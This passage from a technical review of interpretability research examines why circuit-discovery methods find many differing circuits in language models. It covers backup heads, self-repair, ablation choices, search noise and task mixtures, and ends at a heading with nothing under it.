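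Earlier papers had studied head 10.7. Wang and colleagues list it as one of two "Negative Name Mover Heads", which attend to the correct name and lower its score. When they replaced what the head sends to the output with values from sentences about unrelated people, GPT-2's preference for the correct name grew. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the head across ordinary web text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words. It attends to an earlier word that the model is about to predict again and lowers that word's score. The paper also traced the three-edge circuit's route from the first MLP through head 10.7 to the output. For 84.7% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most.

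The three-edge circuit most likely finds the right name by counting how often each name occurs. An attention head has separate inputs for deciding where to attend and what to pass on, and the circuit keeps only the second. Without information about where to attend, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If each occurrence of a name lowers that name's score, "Mary" ends up with the higher score.

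In the intact model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. If this account is right, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer from a head that normally makes that answer less likely. GPT-2's weights can perform the computation, but that is poor evidence that GPT-2 uses it. The same doubt applies to other circuits that a mask search finds.

The three edges are hard to replace for the IOI task as a whole. When Chen and colleagues deleted them from existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They then split the prompts by whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence, and found accurate circuits without the three edges for each half. They conclude that the edges seem indispensable only because the two halves are treated as one task.

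However, splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. A circuit that always ranks the first name higher would be right on every prompt in one half and none in the other, without detecting any repetition. On the mixture it would be right only half the time, so the search could not use this shortcut. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models (2026)* found more generally that a circuit for one variant of a task often fails on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 86 had circuits that transferred in only one direction.

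### Does the mathematics guarantee several circuits?

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that large models should have many circuits per task. It starts by treating a circuit's output as a sum:

$$z_C(x) = z_0(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x) + r_C(x)$$

Here $z_C(x)$ is the scores that circuit $C$ gives to the candidate answers on prompt $x$, $z_0(x)$ is a reference output shared by all circuits, $J_e(x)$ is the contribution of edge $e$, and $r_C(x)$ is a small error. Two circuits with no edges in common behave alike if the contributions of their edges add up to nearly the same total.

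The scores don't have to match exactly. If the right answer leads by at least $\gamma$ and every score changes by less than $\gamma/2$, the right answer still leads, because its score falls by less than half the lead and any other score rises by less than half.

The remaining step is a counting argument. Let every contribution lie between $-B$ and $B$, and consider circuits with $s$ of the $E$ available edges. Divide the range of possible totals into cells of width $\delta$ for each of the $D$ numbers that the test records (scores times prompts). Two circuits must fall into the same cell if

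$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

that is, if there are more circuits than cells. The left side grows very fast with the number of edges, and this is why Chen and colleagues expect large models to have many interchangeable circuits.

But the right side also grows very fast as the number of prompts increases. With 20 edges, there are 184,756 possible circuits of 10 edges. If $B$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.5, and the only number recorded for each prompt is the correct name's lead over the wrong one, there are 41 cells per prompt.

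| Prompts | Cells | Circuits that must share the fullest cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | at least 4,507 |
| 2 | 1,681 | at least 110 |
| 3 | 68,921 | at least 3 |
| 4 | 2,825,761 | no guarantee |

Guaranteeing low overlap is even harder. The fullest cell would have to contain more than 60,627 circuits for the proof to guarantee two that overlap by at most one third, so the proof fails even with one prompt.

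GPT-2 small is larger, but the proof uses a simplified graph with 156 edges, one per attention head or MLP. Even with circuits of 78 edges, the size that gives the most subsets, and cells as wide as the largest contribution, the guarantee fails at 21 prompts. Such pairs of circuits may well exist anyway, because real totals bunch together instead of filling the whole range, and IOI prompts resemble one another. Those regularities, rather than the counting argument, would then explain the pairs.

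The assumptions are also stronger than "mild", the word Chen and colleagues use for them. The sum is a linear approximation around the full model, yet the circuits in the experiments leave out about 97% of the edges. The sum also omits the normalisation steps, which rescale activations between layers. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other but not necessarily with the full model, so they could share the same wrong answers. Chen and colleagues address this by separately assuming that the circuits' scores stay close to the full model's, which already assumes much of the conclusion.

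### Every subset of twelve neurons

Checking every subset of components becomes possible again if one first picks a small group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each.

The study responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. In the demonstration, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Without a certain group of 18 neurons, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Without 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability is 0.91. So the group matters, but four of its neurons, or a different four, might have been enough.

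Yavuz did not test those 18 neurons, because the model was too large for the available hardware. The study instead used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, the model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counts as flipped if the model prefers "Simba" to "Scar" after the replacement.

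| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping subset | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. Within the selected groups, a few neurons were usually enough, and for 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. These counts cover only the selected neurons, so other such subsets may exist elsewhere in the model.

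Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the lead of the right answer over the alternative. Of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4, 13 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The pattern is tentative because there were so few questions and Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the results for one model.

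Still, we would expect this from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three disjoint flipping subsets. If the lead is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

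Yavuz's measurements are roughly consistent with this picture. A model that adds up the neurons' individual effects and scales the total down a little fits the subsets fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90. This supports the additive assumption behind the theorem of Chen and colleagues, at least for small groups. A list of the 12 neurons and their contributions accounts for both disjoint subsets, so they aren't rival algorithms. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise found that language models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

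In an earlier part of the study, Yavuz found a group of neurons that looked important for the wrong reason. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with zero ablation. Setting them all to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Their effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. By the usual standards, this group counted as part of how the model recalls capitals.

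Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals, and the lead did not change. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically deviating by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that this signal was related to the particular capital.

DiscoGP also used zero ablation to find and test its circuits, so some of their edges may only supply a constant that later components need, and many different edges might supply it equally well. This can't explain all of the low overlap, because Edge Pruning replaces missing edges with realistic activations and still found IOI circuits that had little in common.

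## What happens when other components take over from removed ones?

Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever at least one of two identical units, A and B, is 1, and both are 1 on the input we care about. Ablating only one unit changes nothing, because the other is still 1 and is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating both destroys the behaviour. If the network computed AND instead, ablating either unit would destroy the behaviour, because neither would be enough alone.

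A necessity test ablates one component at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the behaviour, while a sufficiency test searches for the smallest sets of components that produce the behaviour when all others are ablated.

| Arrangement | Circuit by necessity | Circuits by sufficiency | Smallest sets whose removal destroys the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | none | A alone, or B alone | A and B together |
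| A AND B | A and B | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |

The two tests give the same result for AND but not for OR, where the necessity test returns an empty circuit and the sufficiency test returns two circuits that share no components. The last column shows that removing either of two disjoint sets of components breaks a single AND circuit, so disjoint sets like those Yavuz found may belong to the same circuit.

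In this example, B does the same thing whether or not A is there, but in language models, removing A often changes what B does. When other components change their contribution after an ablation and this partly restores the behaviour, researchers call it self-repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their IOI circuit. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, yet ablating all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the correct name, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

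Testing faithfulness barely reveals these heads. The smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues reported leaves them out, yet it came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Only the completeness test exposed the omission, and even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of that test. When Wang and colleagues searched for the heads whose ablation would make the circuit and the model differ most, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead.

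Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so should favor networks with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer added to the score of the model's top answer.

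In a 32-layer network, for example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs, so much of this "repair" was a reduction in how far they lowered the score.

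### Suppression, rescaling and a few neurons

On IOI, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the model's preference for the correct name, a behaviour McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. If the name movers stop predicting that name, the head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss and can look like repair. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on IOI to head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10.

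The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the copying stops, and they raise the name's score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several models, using general text rather than single tasks. They measured each head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the correct token's score without going through other components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

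Part of this involves no other head or neuron at all. Before it computes the final scores, a model rescales its internal state by dividing it by a measure of its size (LayerNorm). Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the correct token's score $\ell$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

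where $D$ is the head's direct effect and $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose that $\ell$ is 15, $D$ is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.3 and the second 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offset, on average, about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most. They caution that this figure is only a rough guide, and they also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

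A few neurons in the last MLP layer also contribute. If one component adds $x$ to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the first removes both contributions, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different prompts involved different neurons. Rushing and Nanda gave no overall share for this mechanism because it would depend too much on the details of the experiment.

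They also found that self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely.

More speculatively, they suggest that heads in several layers can do the same job, and that the first head to do it removes the signal that the job still needs doing. In support, they report that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated. The backup heads also start copying names on IOI when given the input that the name movers normally receive.

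### Looking for backups after the damage

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups, since removing a spare from an intact model does little. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_{P} - z_{P \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}})$$

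Here $u$ is the head, $P$ is the primary set, and $z$ is the model's scores for all tokens after ablating the components in its subscript. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as its variance across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts.

Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They checked how well the ranking picked out the eight documented backups. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would give 0.5.

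| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best of the other intact-model scores | 0.67 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect between the two | 0.94 |

The growth score depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of only 0.40. LayerNorm's rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because holding it fixed raised the AUC to 0.98. Still, some heads near the top of the ranking are not documented backups. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top and would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.56.

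Gong and colleagues tested whether the eight top-ranked heads did the repairing by removing the name movers and holding these eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. This reduced the correct name's lead by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backup heads and 0.27, with a large spread, for eight random heads.

The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Across 12 other test cases, the score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the score to choose heads to complete circuits that continue repeated sequences. The chosen heads did better than random ones in every model but beat the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five of the eight.

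Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Their example is a network whose output depends on

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and $b$ is the backup's activation. While $q$ is 1, changing $b$ has no effect. Once $q$ is 0, the output depends entirely on $b$. Single ablations therefore leave the backup's role unidentified, and a joint ablation reveals it.

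With values of 0 and 1, however, this formula is $q$ OR $b$, and the proof sets $b$ to 1 in the intact model. The "dormant" backup is therefore active all along, the same as unit B in the opening example. A growth score does not distinguish a component that switches on from one that was already running in parallel.

The real backups were also active in the intact model, where Gong and colleagues measured them adding 0.57 to the correct name's lead. Removing the name movers raised this contribution to 1.68, and the overall lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

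### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already counteracting the removed component. In their view, the ablation only removes what those components were counteracting and does not activate spare ones.

Their main experiments use four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs in one fact and has the opposite answer. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, the "core", that carry more than half of the right answer's lead. Instead of just deleting the core, they set it to a range of values:

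$$a_\lambda = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

Here $a$ is a core neuron's activation on the statement and $a'$ is its activation on the partner. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model. When $\lambda$ is 0, the neuron has the same activation on both statements. When $\lambda$ is −1, its activation on the statement becomes $a'$, as in an interchange intervention.

Any ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. If $a$ is 3 and $a'$ is 1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well past the value for the opposite answer. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, the same ablation is a dose of −20. This variation in dose could explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

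At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit $r$ supported the right answer. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the same dose, and recorded how far the right answer's lead fell. They call this quantity $E_r$ and propose that it follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a positive slope $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. One with a negative slope is a counterweight. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one neuron has an intercept of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On this line, its contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 after a full swap, so it counts against the right answer throughout, but by a shrinking amount. The contribution of a spare that switched on only after serious damage would instead stay flat and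 then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had selected units whose weights were linked to words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". The size of a unit's slope correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the core's output weights, which suggests that the coupling is built into the network. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked.

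The lines were fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 and tested at ½ and −½, where they explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But quadratic curves through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, and the response levelled off beyond −1. The "law" is therefore an approximation that holds within the normal range of activations. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of prompts, so a response that changed abruptly, at a different dose for each prompt, could produce much the same slope.

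### What remains of the backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on IOI, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten IOI heads in later layers followed it, including five of the seven that they class as backups. All seven that followed it had negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, more than twice the other nine combined. The other suppression head, 11.10, did not follow the law at first, because it also responds to head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues added 10.7 to the core, 11.10's response became almost linear.

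They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active. This fits well with copy suppression in head 10.7, but the word "counterweight" is misleading for the backup heads. A negative slope means a head contributes more as the name movers weaken, which it can do while supporting the correct name all along. According to Gong and colleagues' figures, the backups do support it. Releasing opposition alone also can't give the correct name a lead of 2.29 once the name movers are removed, so some heads must be supporting it.

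The dose experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that backups are inactive until the model is damaged. Wang and colleagues' finding still holds, since other heads do maintain the behaviour after the name movers are removed. The experiments don't show that all self-repair works by a single mechanism, because they cover two narrow tasks and Rushing and Nanda found substantial rescaling effects on general text.

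### Three reasons why an ablation may do little

Three toy networks with components A and B show how to tell the possibilities apart. In the first, A and B are both active and the output is A OR B. In the second, B contributes nothing while A works, but supplies the missing 1 when A is removed. In the third, A adds 1 and B responds by subtracting 0.7.

| Intervention | Parallel pathways | Dormant backup | Counterweight |
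|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original output | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

In all three networks, removing A lowers the output by less than the 1 that A contributes. Gong and colleagues' growth score distinguishes the counterweight from the other two, because removing B matters less once A is gone in the counterweight network and more in the others. Holding B fixed distinguishes the parallel pathways, because it lowers the output in every network except that one. Both tests are needed to tell all three apart. Real components can also combine these mechanisms. The IOI backups, for example, are partly active before the ablation and become more active after it.

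Parallel pathways do yield several valid circuits. Each one operates in the intact network and is sufficient alone, although neither is the complete explanation.

When circuit B is a dormant backup for circuit A, only A produces the behaviour in normal use. B also passes a sufficiency test on its own, but only because the test ablates A, which activates B. Some of the low-overlap IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found may have passed for this reason. B still belongs in an account of what the network would do after damage, and anyone planning to disable a harmful mechanism by deleting it needs that account first.

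When B is a counterweight, the network still has only one circuit for the behaviour, because B cannot produce it without A. The ablation test is still misleading, because it puts A's importance at 0.3. That is how much the network loses without A, but it understates A's contribution, which is 1 while B opposes it.

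## Does the multiplicity lie in the network or in the tests?

A network with two parallel pathways has two valid circuits because it contains two mechanisms. But researchers can also find several circuits when there is only one mechanism. Their tests may be too weak to reject circuits that the network doesn't use, or their search may be noisy and return a different circuit each time. The "task" may also mix inputs that the network handles differently, so each circuit is right about some of them.

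These accounts make different predictions, although more than one of them could hold for the same model.

| Reason for finding several circuits | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The network runs several mechanisms | They all survive more data and stricter tests. Removing one leaves the behaviour intact, and removing all of them destroys it. |
| The tests are too weak | Stricter tests reject most of the circuits. |
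| The search is noisy | With more data, or after combining many searches, the results settle on one circuit. |
| The task is a mixture | Each circuit fails on some inputs. Sorting the inputs leaves one circuit for each kind. |

### Noise in the search

Many search methods score every edge on every prompt and keep the edges with the highest average scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much these scores vary. In GPT-2 small, it calculated the scores exactly, by changing one edge's activation at a time, and found that a typical edge's score varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With the faster gradient estimates that EAP uses, the variation often exceeded the average.

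They then resampled each set of prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two of these circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. When they generated new prompts or rephrased the old ones, the overlap was about 80%.

The variation in scores doesn't fully explain an overlap of 56%. If an edge's score has a standard deviation of half its average, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 5% of that average. With EAP's extra noise it might be 10 or 15%. An edge that scored 50% above the cut-off should almost always stay in the circuit. The low overlap makes more sense if many edges lie close to the cut-off, so that small changes in score can move them in or out of the circuit.

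Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found by seven variants of EAP with the most typical of those circuits. On IOI, one variant's circuit overlapped with the typical one by only 7%. However, these IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts. These results show that the method is unreliable for circuits this small, but they give little evidence about how many good explanations the model has.

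Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results don't prove that an explanation is non-identifiable, because larger samples or better estimates might remove the instability.

### Circuits that differ but work alike

If noise is the main cause, circuits with different edges should still do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. Four versions of the task used words from different frequency bands (rarer or more common in the model's training data), and a fifth, the control, sampled words according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each version in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

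Most of the variety among the circuits for rare and common words came from rerunning the search. In all five models, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits for different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands.

To see what the differing edges do, Makou and colleagues next took the edges that ACDC had selected for all five versions of the task and added those it had selected for only one. This improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band the added edges came from. So edges that looked specific to rare words were helping with copying in general. Only about 1% of these edges turned up in all three searches.

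The circuits also had a shared core. In the models above 70M, the edges that ACDC selected for at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges it selected for all five recovered only 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. A majority vote evidently keeps useful edges that a single search can miss. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

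To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the networks, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table depended on MLPs. In these networks, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

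We would expect good transfer if the search were noisy, but also if the network had two parallel copying routes. ACDC deletes edges as long as the output barely changes, so if both routes handled words of every frequency, it would delete one more or less by accident, and the other would work on every frequency band. The two-rule networks don't cover this case, because each prompt there needed only one rule. Makou and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't settle whether the models have independent pathways, so the "One Mechanism" in their title claims more than their results show.

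Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to below 0.5%. This is evidence against completely separate routes, because a route that shared no edges with the removed circuit should have kept working.

Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer matched the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, as it did within a band. But the swap worked best in the last fifth of the network. The answer is largely determined by then, so the swap would also succeed if two different computations had produced results in the same format.

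### How the scoring rule decides what passes

Whether a circuit passes depends on how one scores it. Makou and colleagues compared two scoring rules. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation, which they say most earlier studies used, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and only one is in the circuit, source-level evaluation keeps all 200.

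For the edges common to all five versions of the copying task, accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where edge-level accuracy was only about 12%. Source-level evaluation also gives the same score to two circuits that draw on the same components, even if they have no edges in common. Some of the multiplicity in earlier work may therefore come from the scoring rule.

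The kind of ablation matters too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores change considerably with seemingly minor details of the method. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) takes their work to mean that the best circuit depends on both the prompts and the method of evaluation. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for circuit research, changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, so the toolkit reports several checks instead of a single score.

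Makou and colleagues encountered the same problem. Their circuits had a small accuracy advantage of 0.016–0.029 on the band they came from when other edges carried activations from altered prompts. The advantage was no longer significant when those edges carried zeros or averages, and they concluded that it was an artefact of the ablation. But zeros also reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the larger models, which left little to compare.

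### Two analysts, one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines how much such choices matter in combination. Its scenario involves two competent analysts who have to describe the same model in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. They differ only in settings that published work supports. The study covers IOI in GPT-2 small and varies the search objective, ablation, altered prompts, evaluation metric, threshold, prompt template and random seed, for a total of 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turns each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

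Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because no circuit met the threshold in the others. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and two claims differed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41%) was a distributed circuit in the early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%).

These two claims could describe parts of one mechanism, though Mahale regards them as contradictory. In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, some heads in early layers detect the repeated name, and heads in late layers copy the other name to the output. A circuit of ten edges might capture only the last step, while one with 10,000 edges might include more early components than late ones.

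The results partly support this reading. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more all led to the same claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. So circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement, but the analysts would still often disagree about where the behaviour is located.

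Sampling noise caused almost none of the disagreement. Fixing the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts, reduced disagreement from 73.2% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced it more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. A new sample of prompts may change many individual edges, as Méloux and colleagues found, without moving most of the circuit from late layers to early ones.

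### Do the two studies conflict?

Mahale argues that the IOI circuits are not interchangeable in the way that Makou and colleagues describe. Interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right and the same prompts wrong. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts and kappa was 0.015, which implies that unrelated errors would have produced agreement on 59.7%.

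A kappa near zero is weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms. If each circuit is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of 0. They might use the same mechanism and differ only in a few edges that add noise. Random guessing also gives a kappa near 0, and Mahale's smallest circuits did little better than that, choosing the right name 51% of the time. These circuits had ten edges and made up a third of the total.

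The same calculation applies to the copying circuits. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models. These circuits were right on roughly 87–96% of prompts, so pairs with unrelated errors would have agreed on 77–92%. Kappa was therefore probably close to zero here too. In both studies, the agreement between circuits mostly reflects their accuracy.

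It is still odd that kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's most accurate circuits, since circuits with a common mechanism should do poorly on the same difficult prompts. The mechanisms may differ, but scoring the circuits on different samples of prompts would also produce a low kappa.

The studies also compared very different collections of circuits.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
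| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample of prompts | Seven analytic choices |
| Circuit size | About 400–3,600 edges | 10–10,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's own (above 70M) | 51–95%, rising with size |
| Combinations without a circuit | None | 52% |

Mahale also had to discard 78% of the combinations for sufficiency, a metric based on what a circuit can do alone, but only 0.3% of those for comprehensiveness, which is based on the damage that removing the circuit does. More than half of the remaining circuits had therefore passed only a test of necessity, which is probably how circuits that perform no better than guessing could stay in the comparison.

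The results are therefore compatible. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that could all do the task and found them largely interchangeable. Mahale's collection includes many that could not, and it shows how much a report can change with the analyst's method. Neither study establishes how many mechanisms the model uses. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying study, which would remove one difference between the studies.

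### When one task is really several

Some disagreements between circuits come from the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in Llama-3.1-8B. In entity binding, the prompt lists several boxes with the item in each, and the model has to name the item in one of them.

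| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, yet a search on a mixture of the two tasks returned a single circuit that handled both. About 98% of its edges appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. A single circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness while combining two mechanisms.

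The same can happen within a task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. In 43 of the study's 136 pairs of task variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant, while in 7 pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant. Those 7 pairs are the clearest evidence that the model handles variants of one task differently.

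The 86 pairs with one-way transfer are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. They attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words.

The same study sorted the prompts automatically before searching for circuits, grouping them by which edges mattered for each one. This separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs, but for the remaining pairs the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts.

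A mixture of inputs can't explain all the multiplicity, though. Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap that both produced the right name on every prompt. If each had captured the mechanism for only some of the prompts, it should have failed on the rest.

### Circuits that the search creates

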